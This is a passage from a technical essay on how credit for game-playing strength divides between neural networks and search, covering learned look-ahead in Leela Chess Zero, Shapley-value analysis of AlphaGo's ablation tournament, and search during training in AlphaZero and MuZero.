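AlphaGo and AlphaZero are standard examples of Symbolic[Neuro], since the search controls the program and calls the network to evaluate each new position. The label describes how the program works during a game. AlphaZero's network without the search would fit the first type, because it turns an encoded board into a move. Its training resembles the third, because the network learns from the results of a symbolic search. One program can therefore fit three of Kautz's types, depending on where the system's boundary is drawn. The types also don't measure how much each part contributes to a program's strength, and a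 subroutine can contribute most of it.

### Networks that look ahead internally

Every boundary so far assumes that search is separate code. But a trained network might compute future moves within its own layers, so switching off the search code would leave some look-ahead in place. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tested this using only the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong open-source program modeled on AlphaZero. Without search, that network reaches a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess.

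The network has 15 layers and keeps separate internal values (*activations*) for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can test which squares affect a decision. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn has to take it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead to the rook move, its activations for h4 should affect whether it outputs the knight move.

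The team started from 900,000 puzzles with a single winning move. They discarded those that a weaker version of Leela could solve, since simple rules of thumb might be enough for these, and those that the full network got wrong, which left about 22,500. For each remaining puzzle, they slightly altered the board so that the best move changed. They then ran the network on the original board, but replaced the activations for one square at one layer with those from the altered board.

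Replacing the layer 10 activations for the destination of White's *next* move (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Apart from the altered square and the destination of the first move, replacing the activations for the most influential other square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average. The team also trained a small classifier to read the destination of the next move from the activations. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% when they used a copy of the network with random weights.

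One connection seemed to carry information from the later move back to the earlier one. Setting this connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million like it, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. This result is hard to explain if the network only recognises patterns in the current position.

The results show that look-ahead affects the network's choice in some difficult positions, but not how often it does so in ordinary games, because the team chose puzzles that seemed to require it. The effects were also weaker when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move instead of, for example, capturing a sacrificed piece there. Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play, so they could not tell whether the network compares alternatives, which they would call search. Cruz (2025) studied the same program further in *Understanding the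 learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. He found evidence that the network considers several lines and processes information up to seven moves ahead, counting each player's move separately, though this varied greatly with the position.

Leela's training makes it harder to decide whether deep learning or search deserves credit for the look-ahead inside its network. Its developers trained the network to imitate the results of MCTS run with an earlier network, so it may have learned to look ahead by copying a program that searched. These experiments can't show whether the look-ahead would have appeared without search in training.

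Internal look-ahead also doesn't always decide the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read out the move that the same network would have chosen after each layer. In some puzzles, this was the winning move at an intermediate layer but not at the final output. They called these "forgotten puzzles" and, using filters like those of the earlier study, found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 solved puzzles.

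The look-ahead was working in the forgotten puzzles. A classifier could read the next move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles, and cutting the connection described above again made the correct move less likely. The network seems to have rejected the solutions because it rated them as risky. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, 57% of the forgotten ones involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones. When the researchers changed the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles in their larger set. On the general set, the same change raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 puzzles newly solved and 129 no longer solved.

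This is good evidence that a learned preference for safe moves can override look-ahead. It doesn't show how the network implements that preference, and the researchers ran their causal tests on only one network. They also measured "safety" with terms from Stockfish's hand-written formula, which may not match the network's concepts. The preference is not just a defect, because the final layer helped the program on puzzles that it did solve.

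External search corrected most of these mistakes. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search used in Leela's training on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average. Even a very shallow search might have helped, because in 97% of the forgotten puzzles the network's value output rated the position after the correct move above the one after the move it had chosen. So search may improve play partly by recovering good moves that the network had found and then dropped.

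Evidence that a network can learn to plan without any search in training comes from another game, Sokoban. The player pushes boxes onto targets, and one bad push can make a level impossible to finish. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network trained by trial and error on 8×8 levels with four boxes. The network had no simulator and wasn't trained to imitate a tree search. They counted the network as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions.

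Researchers trained simple classifiers to read from the agent's network, for each square, whether and from which direction the agent would next step onto it, and which way it would next push a box off it. Together these predictions usually traced connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes seemed to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. In some levels the network formed an obvious route, then replaced it when the route turned out to be blocked. The plans also became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before acting, which gave it more time to compute.

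The team tested whether the plans controlled behavior by building levels with a short route and a long one, then altering the activations to favor the long one. At the last layer, this made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of attempts, compared with 27.8% for random changes of similar size. It made the agent push a box the long way in 80.6% of attempts, compared with 4.1% for random changes. The box result was much weaker at the first layer, where the figures were 56.2% and 31.5%.

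Bush and colleagues showed that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce something very like search inside a network. They have direct experimental evidence that the network's plans guide its actions, but their evidence that it evaluates those plans consists mostly of examples. They also tested it on Sokoban, which has no opponent and no hidden information. The network's design helps too, because its internal grid matches the board and it repeats its computation three times before each step. The team found signs of planning in agents without the repetition and in another type of network, but left open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in any environment.

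### Working definitions

From here on, *deep learning* means the trained network and the procedure that adjusts its weights. It includes look-ahead inside the network, even if the network learned it by imitating a search program. *Search* means only look-ahead done by code outside the network. Search during play and search during training count as different contributions, because an experimenter can switch off search during play in a finished program but must train a new network to remove search from training.

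A *component* is any part that an experimenter can remove or replace while leaving a program that still plays. It counts as *added* if it lies outside the network and the procedure that adjusts the network's weights, regardless of which came first. A simulator of the rules counts as a separate component because a search may depend on it. A *hand-built module* is a component whose behavior people wrote for one particular game, which includes a stored list of chess openings but excludes Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). Training signals that people designed for one game also count as hand-built, although the program contains no separate part for them that could be removed. If only the complete program achieved a result, the credit goes to the hybrid system as a whole, and attributing a share to deep learning requires a further comparison.

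## How credit is divided between parts that need each other

Saying that a part caused a gain means that the gain would have been smaller without it. Testing this for AlphaGo's policy network requires comparing AlphaGo's rating with that of a similar program that has no policy network. An ablation supplies the second rating, but the result depends on how the experimenter sets it up.

The experimenter must first decide what replaces the part. AlphaGo's tree search needs a prior probability for every move, so DeepMind couldn't just delete the policy network. It substituted a *tree policy*, a linear formula like the rollout policy but with more features. The measured loss is therefore the network's advantage over this formula. If the substitute had given every legal move the same probability, the program would probably have played worse, and the same network would have looked more valuable.

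The experimenter must also decide whether to retune or retrain the rest of the program after removing a part. If the rest is left unchanged, the drop in playing strength measures how much the finished program relies on that part. Retuning or retraining it instead measures how much worse the developers would have done without the part, which is closer to what people mean when they ask what caused a historical gain. This second drop is usually smaller, because good developers can partly work around a missing component, but measuring it takes far more work.

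### Why the losses need not add up

If a program wins 80% of its games against some opponent with both a network and a search, but none with only one of them, then removing either part lowers its win rate by 80 percentage points. The two drops add up to 160 points, twice the program's whole win rate. Another program might have two ways of evaluating positions and win 80% of its games with either one or both. Removing just one doesn't change its win rate, so the two drops add up to zero, even though the program would win no games if both were removed.

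Write v(AB) for the result with parts A and B, v(A) and v(B) for the results with only one of them, and v(0) for the result with neither. The *interaction* between the parts is

I = v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(0)

The losses from removing each part in turn add up to the whole gain, v(AB) − v(0), plus the interaction, I, so they equal the whole gain only when I is zero. I is +80 in the first example, because the parts are useless separately, and −80 in the second, because each part can replace the other.

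### AlphaGo's tournament of variants

Silver and colleagues ran a tournament between versions of AlphaGo with different parts missing. Every version had five seconds per move on one machine with 48 processors and eight graphics chips.

| Policy network | Value network | Rollouts | Tree search | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2,890 |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 2,416 |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 2,177 |
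| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2,077 |
| No | Yes | No | Yes | 1,655 |
| Yes | No | No | No | 1,517 |
| No | No | Yes | Yes | 1,457 |

The version in the last row searches with rollouts and has no networks. Adding both networks raises its rating by 1,433 points, but each network's share of that gain depends on which is added first.

| Order | Policy network | Value network | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy network first | 2,416 − 1,457 = 959 | 2,890 − 2,416 = 474 | 1,433 |
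| Value network first | 2,890 − 2,077 = 813 | 2,077 − 1,457 = 620 | 1,433 |
| Average of the two orders | 886 | 547 | 1,433 |

Adding both networks to the bare search gains 1,433 Elo points. Adding only one at a time gives gains of 959 and 620, which add up to 1,579, or 146 more than the combined gain. Removing one at a time from the full program gives losses of 813 and 474, which add up to 1,287, or 146 less than the combined gain. This interaction of −146 points means that the networks' contributions overlap slightly, at least in Elo points.

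The averages in the last row are *Shapley values*, which come from a 1953 paper by the game theorist Lloyd Shapley about dividing the earnings of a group among its members. For n parts, the value of part i is

φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(parts before i, plus i) − v(parts before i)]

where the sum runs over all n! orders in which the parts could join. The values always add up to the whole gain. A part that never changes the result gets nothing, and two interchangeable parts get equal credit. These are good reasons to prefer Shapley values to removal losses as a way of dividing credit. But the average gives equal weight to every order, including orders in which nobody would have built the program.

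The rollouts make credit harder to divide. Removing them from the full program lowers its rating by 713 points, more than removing the value network does. Which way of evaluating positions works better also depends on the policy network. Without that network, the value network alone is rated 198 points above rollouts alone, but when each is combined with the policy network, rollouts are 239 points ahead. Silver and colleagues regard the two as complementary. The value network estimates the result of games between strong but slow players, while a rollout gives the exact score of a game between weak but fast ones.

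A three-way Shapley calculation for the policy network, value network and rollouts would need ratings for all eight combinations of these parts within the search, but the table has only six. The missing two have neither a value network nor rollouts, so they would have no way to evaluate an unfinished position. Someone could add a rule, such as rating every unfinished position as even, but the credit would then depend partly on that rule.

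The division of credit also depends on the scale used to measure strength. Elo points can't measure a part's share of total strength, but they can measure its share of a gain. On the Elo scale, the policy network gets 62% of the gain and the value network gets 38%. Bradley–Terry strength grows tenfold for every 400 Elo points. If the version without networks has a strength of 1 on this scale, the policy network alone raises it to about 250, the value network alone to about 35, and the two together to about 3,800. The shares become 53% and 47%, and the interaction between the networks changes from slightly negative to strongly positive. Whether the two networks "need each other" therefore also depends on the scale.

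### Networks without search and search without networks

The same table can seem to show that either deep learning or search was responsible for nearly all of AlphaGo's strength. Removing both networks from the full program lowers its rating by 1,433 points, which suggests that deep learning was responsible. Keeping only the policy network, with no search, lowers it by 1,373 points, which suggests that search was. Each half alone is rated near 1,500.

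However, the second change removes rollouts and the value network as well as the search, leaving only the policy network. The 1,373-point drop therefore partly reflects the loss of a neural network. The value network could have chosen moves without a tree by rating the position after each legal move, but DeepMind's tournament did not include such a version. In a narrower comparison, adding only search and rollouts to the policy network raises the rating from 1,517 to 2,416. That 899-point gain comes from parts outside deep learning, used together with the policy network.

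Dividing credit between search and networks would also require a program with neither, perhaps one that always plays the move its linear formula likes best. DeepMind published no rating for such a program. Call it b, and count rollouts as part of the search. The Shapley values are then

Search: ½ × [(1,457 − b) + (2,890 − 1,517)] = (2,830 − b) / 2

Networks: ½ × [(1,517 − b) + (2,890 − 1,457)] = (2,950 − b) / 2

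On these figures, the credit is close to equal. The networks get 60 points more than the search whatever the value of b, because the difference in credit equals the rating gap between the two halves.

That near-tie depends on which network is used for "AlphaGo without search". The policy-only version in the table used the network trained on human games. DeepMind also had a copy improved through self-play, which won more than 80% of its games against the original when neither searched. Under the Elo formula, this is a gap of at least 240 points, which would give the stronger network a rating of roughly 1,760. Using that network reduces the loss from removing search from 1,373 points to about 1,130, and increases the networks' lead in credit from 60 points to about 300. People asking what the networks could do alone would probably want the best one available, so the larger lead may be the fairer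 figure. It is only an estimate, because games between closely related networks can exaggerate differences in strength.

A single rating per program also hides some of the results. The policy-only version is rated just 60 points above the version that searches without networks, which implies a score of about 59% between them, but it won 78% of their games. Yet the version without networks did better against the open-source program Pachi, winning 78% of its games while the policy-only version won 55%. Which version did better depended on the opponent, so the ratings used in any Shapley calculation are compromises.

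The table also contradicts Brundage's 2016 essay, which counted among its most interesting findings that AlphaGo without MCTS had outperformed every existing program that used MCTS. The policy-only version, with 1,517 points, rated above the open-source programs Pachi (1,298) and Fuego (1,148). But the commercial programs Crazy Stone and Zen had 1,929 and 1,888, and the network won only 8% of its games against Crazy Stone. Even the self-play network's estimated 1,760 is lower than either.

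The abstract of the AlphaGo paper makes a more modest claim, that the networks without search played at the level of leading MCTS programs. This is accurate for Pachi but somewhat overstated for Crazy Stone. Elsewhere the paper says that AlphaGo without rollouts exceeded all other Go programs, but that version, rated 2,177, still searched a tree using both networks. Brundage may have confused it with the networks playing without search. The corrected finding is still impressive, because a network that processed each position once was competitive with a program running 400,000 simulations per move.

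### Parts tuned to each other

A part's strength on its own can be a poor guide to its value in a hybrid. Without search, the self-play policy network was a much stronger player than the network trained on human games, but it did worse than that network when Silver and colleagues put it into AlphaGo's search. They suggest this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, which is useful to a search, whereas self-play training concentrates on the single best move. The value network, however, worked better when DeepMind trained it on games by the stronger self-play network.

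Speed matters too. DeepMind compared several policy networks with the one AlphaGo used, first as players without search and then inside AlphaGo.

| Policy network | Time per position | Wins without search | Wins inside AlphaGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's own | 4.8 ms | 50% | 50% |
| Larger | 7.1 ms | 67% | 55% |
| Larger, averaged over eight rotations and reflections of the board | 55.3 ms | 69% | 5% |

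The averaged network was the best player without search, but it performed very badly as a component of AlphaGo because it could process far fewer positions in the same five seconds. An experimenter who tested it only inside AlphaGo would conclude that a more accurate network made the program worse, which would be true on that hardware but misleading as a measure of the network's own strength.

AlphaGo's variants also differed in computing power. In the full program, the policy network had two graphics chips and the value network six. When DeepMind removed one network, the other got all eight. The version without networks used none, so its rating doesn't show how well a search designed to use the whole machine could have played. Reallocating the chips probably made a modest difference to the versions with one network, since in DeepMind's hardware tests the full program gained only 40 points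 when it went from four chips to eight. But the full program was rated 709 points lower with one chip than with eight, so the networks would have received far less credit if DeepMind had compared the versions on one chip.

Researchers must choose what to count as a part. *Who's responsible?* (2019) extended the Shapley value to divide credit between a learning algorithm and the data it learns from. Doing this for AlphaGo would mean counting the 30 million positions from human games as a part. The tournament results can't be used for that calculation, because every version with a policy network had learned from those games.

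### Giving credit to whichever part came first

When a question is historical, there is reason to exclude some of the orders that a Shapley value averages over. Kotthoff, Fréchette and colleagues (2018) proposed a *temporal Shapley value* in *Quantifying Algorithmic Improvements over Time*, which uses only orders consistent with the dates of invention. They developed it for collections of algorithms from which a user can run whichever works best on a given problem. Their small example has three problems, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and four algorithms.

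| Algorithm | Year | Solves | Score alone | Loss if removed | Shapley value | Temporal Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2016 | x₁ and x₂ | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2015 | x₁ | 1 | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| 3 | 2015 | x₂ | 1 | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| 4 | 2017 | x₃ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Algorithm 1 performs best on its own, but removing it would make no difference if the others were available, and it solved no new problems when it appeared. All four measures of credit are correct, but each describes a different kind of contribution.

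The measures also rank real programs differently. *A case study of algorithm selection for the traveling thief problem* (2016) compared algorithms for a puzzle that combines planning a route with choosing which items to carry. One algorithm had the lowest score alone and the lowest Shapley value, yet adding it to all the others improved the result more than doing the same with any other algorithm. It usually performed badly but presumably did well on cases where the rest failed.

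Kotthoff and colleagues applied their measure to versions of quicksort, a method for sorting lists. A version from 2009 was the fastest and had the highest ordinary Shapley value. The temporal value instead gave most credit to a 1961 version, since later versions mostly refined an idea that already worked. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) used the same measure to credit programs that solve logic problems.

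In Go, MCTS dates from 2006 and strong deep policy networks from 2014. If the value network came last, with AlphaGo, the temporal credit is 959 points for the policy network and 474 for the value network. If both networks count as arriving together in AlphaGo, they split the 1,433 points 886 to 547, as before. Either way, the networks get the whole gain over the bare search, including whatever the combination added. If strong networks had come before tree search, the same rule would have given the 1,373 points above the policy-only version to search and the components added with it.

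The temporal value therefore suits the question of what changed around 2015 better than the question of what AlphaGo's strength depended on. Search already existed, so its presence alone could not have caused a new gain, but the networks' gain might have been much smaller without it.

Even as a historical account, 1,433 points is too much credit for the networks. DeepMind's version without networks was 472 points weaker than Crazy Stone, the best earlier program in the tournament. That version's rollouts used less hand-written knowledge of Go than leading programs did, and AlphaGo left out several of their established search techniques, which DeepMind says brought no apparent extra benefit once a policy network was present. Some of the networks' 1,433 points therefore made up for things Crazy Stone already had. The gain that needs explaining is the 961 points by which the full AlphaGo, running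 on one machine, was stronger than Crazy Stone. The tournament didn't include a version of Crazy Stone with DeepMind's networks, which would have been the most direct test of what they added to the best existing program.

### Crossing searches with different sources of knowledge

A better experiment varies search and knowledge separately and tests every combination. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, had to do something like this because their method depended on assigning credit. They used a language model to propose changes to two kinds of code and kept the versions that did well in matches. One was a search procedure meant to work in any game. The other was a set of *heuristics* for one game, used to suggest moves, estimate who is winning and, if the game has hidden information, guess what is hidden.

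Judging a search and a heuristic only by their joint results leads to what the paper calls credit confounding. A mediocre search can look strong because it happens to run with an accurate heuristic, and a good new search can fail because its heuristic is bad. Li and colleagues dealt with this by keeping a fixed reference search, a standard version of MCTS similar to AlphaZero's. They tested each new heuristic with the reference search, and also as a player without search. They scored each new search with two measures:

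Amp = [F(new search) − F(reference search)] / [U − F(reference search)]

Imp = [F(new search) − F(no search)] / [U − F(no search)]

F is the average result with the same heuristic, and U is the best possible result in the game. (The full formulas add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero, and limit the values to between −1 and 1.) Suppose a heuristic scores 0.2 without search, 0.6 with the reference search and 0.7 with a new search, out of a possible 1. Amp is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, so the new search achieves a quarter of the improvement still possible after the reference search. Imp is 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63. Dividing by the improvement still possible lets the researchers compare games with different scoring.

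Both measures hold the heuristic fixed and estimate what the search adds, so they count any benefit from the two fitting together as the search's. Combining the scores over many heuristics and 50 games reduces the effect of a lucky pairing. It doesn't remove the opposite bias, against new searches, because the heuristics developed alongside the reference search and may suit it better than a new one. Li and colleagues list this as a limitation.

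Some of their ablations show parts that can't be credited separately. In one successful search with four new rules, removing any rule made play worse when the search used neural networks, but the effects were mixed when it used written heuristics. Adding a part could also do harm. In Leduc poker, a simplified form of poker, the system with an evolved search, move suggestions and position estimates could lose 0.91 units to a perfectly adapted opponent. This possible loss rose to 1.21 when the researchers added an evolved module that guesses hidden cards from the opponent's actions. An opponent can exploit such guesses by acting deceptively. The researchers hadn't developed the module to resist a perfect opponent, so it might still help against ordinary ones.

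The crossed comparisons help most in dividing credit. For each of several games, the team tested a small neural network trained by trial and error and a written heuristic, each with and without the evolved search. The table shows the first-named side's average score, counting a draw as half a win. Ranges cover search budgets from 100 to 1,600 simulations per move.

| Comparison | Chess | Checkers |
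|---|---|---|
| Network against heuristic, neither with search | 0.8% | 60.0% |
| Network against heuristic, both with search | 9.2–18.8% | 34.9–45.0% |
| Network with search against network alone | 50.0% | 50.0–70.1% |
| Heuristic with search against heuristic alone | 55.0–62.2% | 82.2–100% |

In checkers, the network was ahead of the heuristic when neither used search and behind when both did. The lead without search is uncertain, since its standard error is 11.5 percentage points. It is much clearer that search helped the heuristic more than it helped the network. At 800 simulations, the heuristic with search scored 98.2% against the heuristic alone, equivalent to about 700 Elo points, while the network with search scored 62.9% against the network alone, equivalent to about 90.

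However, those conversions shouldn't be used in a Shapley calculation. Combined with the result without search, they predict that the searching network would score only about 4% against the searching heuristic at that budget, but it scored 41.9%. No single set of Elo ratings fits all four results, a more serious version of the problem in AlphaGo's tournament. One likely reason is that many games started from the same position and followed the same moves to a draw by repetition.

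Repetition also explains why the chess network scored exactly 50% at every budget. The network gave nearly the same value to most quiet positions, so the search kept to the network's preferred moves, and both sides repeated the same moves until the game was drawn. An ablation of this program would show no contribution from search. With the written heuristic, search helped on average, although in one of the five runs it made play worse at the two largest budgets.

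Li and colleagues conclude that search improves on the knowledge it is given but can't replace missing knowledge. Against Stockfish at its weakest setting, the heuristic with search scored 4.7–6.7% and the network with search at most 0.2%. A better search could also add little when the evaluator was already good. The evolved search ranked above the reference search in only 52.9% of 17 games with trained networks, too close to half to show an advantage. It ranked higher in 70.4% of 360 newly generated games with written heuristics.

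The networks' poor results are weak evidence about deep learning in general. The networks were small, and the researchers had trained them without search and then frozen them, whereas AlphaZero's network learned from its own search. In the board game Hex, all of the team's programs scored 0.0% against KataHex, a specialised program built around a neural network. It is also odd to contrast the written heuristics with deep learning, because a language model wrote them. They contain no neural network, so they count as added components when the program plays, but in Deep Blue's time people would have had to write them by hand.

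## Search during play and search during training in Go, chess and shogi

Switching off search in a finished program measures only how much search contributes during play. A network trained to imitate search, as AlphaZero's was, still benefits from the search used in training, because that training shaped its weights.

### The AlphaZero training loop

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero use nearly the same training loop. Starting from random weights, the program repeats four steps.

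1. *Search.* In each position of a self-play game, the program runs MCTS guided by the current network, with 1,600 simulations per move in AlphaGo Zero and 800 in AlphaZero. It adds some random noise to the network's probabilities for the first move of the search, so that it sometimes examines moves that the network would have ruled out.
2. *Play.* The program turns the visit counts N into probabilities, π(a) = N(a)^(1/τ) / Σ N(b)^(1/τ), and plays a move. As Trudeau and Bowling (2023) explain in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, AlphaZero draws its moves at random from π early in the game and later plays the most visited move. The temperature τ controls how strongly π favours that move.
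3. *Record.* When the game ends, the program stores every position together with its π and the final result z, seen from the side of the player to move.
4. *Train.* The training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the loss function from the first section, with its value term (z − v)² and its policy term −**π** · log **p**. The next games use the updated network.

The policy term adjusts the weights to bring the network's move probabilities closer to the search's results. In the earlier example position, the network gave moves A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If 800 simulations end with 200 visits to A, 560 to B and 40 to C, then **π** is 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05 with τ = 1. (With τ = 0.5, B's probability would be 0.88.) With τ = 1, the policy term is 1.10, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.75 if the network's probabilities matched **π** exactly. Each training step changes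 the network's internal score for a move in proportion to π − p, which is −0.25 for A, +0.40 for B and −0.15 for C. The next time this position or a similar one comes up, the network will tend to give B a higher probability before any search.

The value term compares the network's rating of a position with the final result of the game. If the network rated the position at 0.2 and the player to move went on to lose, the error is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44, and training lowers the rating. Search also affects this term, because it chose the moves that led to the result.

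The loop only makes progress if search produces better moves than the raw network. Trudeau and Bowling point out that this requires sufficiently accurate value estimates in the tree. They also note that a full game gives a policy target for every position but only one independent result, which slows the training of the value output. Their variant starts many self-play games from positions in an archive instead of the opening position, and learned faster than standard AlphaZero in Connect Four and 9×9 Go.

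Errors can also carry over from one network to the next, because a wrong value estimate distorts the search, which then produces worse training targets. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) tested this in Connect Four and Chomp, two games for which perfect play is known. Standard AlphaZero became strong in both but did not reliably play perfectly.

### AlphaGo Zero with and without its search

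DeepMind ran the simplest ablation on the finished AlphaGo Zero, removing its search during play. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rated several programs at five seconds per move, along with a player that always chose the move AlphaGo Zero's network rated most probable.

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, full program | 5,185 |
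| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero, raw network | 3,055 |

Search during play was essential to AlphaGo Zero's superhuman strength. Without it, the program's Elo rating falls by 2,130 points. Under the Elo formula, the network alone would score about one point in 200,000 games against the full program, although nobody can check this figure directly.

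The raw network is still strong. It is only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, which gives it an expected score of 37% against that program. In about two years, a network playing without search had nearly matched the hybrid that first beat a professional. But this network had learned from 29 million games in which search chose the moves, so its strength doesn't show that search is unnecessary in Go.

Another experiment in the same paper isolates part of deep learning's contribution. The team trained four network designs on the same self-play games and ran each with AlphaGo Zero's search. Two used AlphaGo Lee's older design, and two used *residual* layers, which add a correction to their input instead of replacing it. One version in each pair had separate policy and value networks, and the other combined them. Residual layers raised the rating by over 600 points, and combining the networks added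 about 600 more.

This gain of roughly 1,200 points came from better network design, with the search method and training data held fixed. A small part of it came indirectly, because the combined network ran faster and so allowed more search in five seconds. Silver and colleagues thought the main benefit was that one network had to learn features useful for both tasks.

The same paper also compared learning from search with learning from people. A network of the same design, trained on human games, predicted professionals' moves better than the self-play network did. Yet when both played with search, the self-play program overtook the human-trained one within 24 hours of training. Accuracy at predicting experts' moves therefore did not reliably indicate playing strength. The two networks differed in both the moves they learned to imitate and the games they were trained on, so the comparison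 doesn't isolate the effect of the search targets.

### How the gain depends on the amount of search

A single figure for the contribution of search does not show how much search the program ran. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained an AlphaZero-style chess network from scratch in two and a half days on a machine with eight graphics chips. He then played the same set of weights against Stockfish 13 at several fixed search limits.

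| Searches per move | Rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The first 100 searches add 798 points, half of the total gain of 1,593. After that, each tenfold increase adds less, perhaps partly because of frequent draws. The ratings are uncertain by about 50 points either way, and the raw network's rating was 1,717 rather than 1,658 when Braun used a stronger Stockfish setting as its opponent. None of this changes the overall pattern. An experimenter would credit search with twice as many points by comparing the raw network with the strongest version instead of the 100-search version.

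How much a program gains from extra search also depends on what guides that search. Silver and colleagues at DeepMind found that AlphaZero gained more from longer thinking time than Stockfish did in chess or Elmo, the leading shogi program, did in shogi. This was surprising because many researchers believed that alpha-beta search was inherently better for these games. AlphaZero won 90 of 100 games against Elmo, drew 2 and lost 8, while searching about 40,000 positions a second to Elmo's 35 million. The result shows that the number of positions searched is a poor measure of what search contributes, but it doesn't show that AlphaZero's search method, MCTS, is better, because the programs also evaluate positions differently.

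### Search can hide a weak network

Tic-tac-toe is small enough that researchers can check a network against perfect play in every position. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, trained AlphaZero on the game and played 1,000 games against a perfect opponent for each of five training runs. With search, AlphaZero quickly learned to play optimally, but its results were considerably worse when he replayed the games without search. He argues that search gives the network a crutch, because the averaged results of many simulations can be good enough to win even when the network has not learned the right move.

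The drop partly reflects how the raw network's moves were chosen. Grupen picked them at random, weighted by the network's probabilities, whereas AlphaGo Zero's raw network always played the most probable move. With random selection, a network that gave every correct move a 90% probability would still make at least one mistake in about a third of games that required four correct choices. Always playing the most probable move might have recovered some of the lost strength.

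The network's values were also unreliable. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, compared these values with the true result of every legal tic-tac-toe position. Sometimes the policy output picked a winning move while the value output confidently predicted a loss. The largest errors came in positions the program had rarely or never visited in training. The loss function does not require the two outputs to agree, and the search can play well without correcting these errors.

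The researchers then changed the training. For some self-play moves, the program chose by its value output instead of by search, and it also trained on rotated, reflected or colour-swapped positions that its value output rated inconsistently. These changes reduced the disagreement between the two outputs by up to 76%. In Grupen's thesis, the changed program also had a much stronger raw network, although both versions played optimally with search. Removing search would therefore weaken the original program much more than the changed one. The effect of an ablation depends partly on whether the training process trained the network to play well without search.

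### Removing search from training

DeepMind researchers measured what search contributes to a network's weights by training new versions of MuZero, AlphaZero's successor with a learned model of the game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) explains that this model predicts only the rewards, values and move probabilities that the search needs, not what the board or screen will look like. MuZero kept the search but used the learned model in place of a simulator. It remained superhuman in chess, shogi and Go and set new records on Atari games, so the simulator was replaceable.

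Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, separated three uses of search in MuZero: producing the targets that the network learns to imitate, choosing the moves that generate training data, and choosing moves in the final test. They trained versions with different combinations of these uses on eight tasks, including two Atari games, Sokoban, three simulated control problems and 9×9 Go, with ten training runs per task. Scores are scaled so that 0% is the level of an untrained network and 100% is the level of full MuZero.

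| Version | Training targets | Moves during training | Moves in the test | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | One-step look-ahead | Raw network | Raw network | 46.7% |
| Learn | Tree search | Raw network | Raw network | 68.5% |
| Data | One-step look-ahead | Tree search | Raw network | 66.7% |
| Full MuZero | Tree search | Tree search | Tree search | 100% |

The first three versions all play without search when tested, so the differences between them must come from how search changed the weights during training. Using search only for the training targets closed about 41% of the gap between One-Step and full MuZero. Using it only to choose moves during training closed about 38%, presumably because better moves lead to more useful positions to learn from. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that planning is most useful during learning. This is direct evidence that much of a raw network's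 performance can come from search used during training.

The experiment doesn't give a figure for deep learning without any look-ahead, because even One-Step uses the learned model to look one step ahead when it computes its targets. The medians also don't show how much search matters in Go, because most of the tasks depend more on good habits than on exact calculation, and only 9×9 Go was a traditional board game. In 9×9 Go, full MuZero used 150 simulations per move and won 72% of its games against Pachi, a program at the level of a strong amateur. Removing search during play probably weakens play more at the level of AlphaGo Zero on a full board, where the drop was 2,130 points.

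The team also varied the kind of search used in training. Looking just two steps ahead worked surprisingly well even in Go, and simple rollouts did as well as a more elaborate tree search except in the tasks that required the most reasoning. Much of the benefit of search in training may therefore come from modest look-ahead repeated millions of times. In a simplified Pac-Man game, search with a good enough model could make up for small differences between new mazes and the training mazes, but it did not produce strong play in mazes of a very different kind.

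### Trading training for search

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the rate at which training and search during play can substitute for each other in Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 AlphaZero networks of various sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 snapshots during training and played them against one another. For some snapshots on the 9×9 board, he also varied the number of positions searched during play, from 1 to 512.

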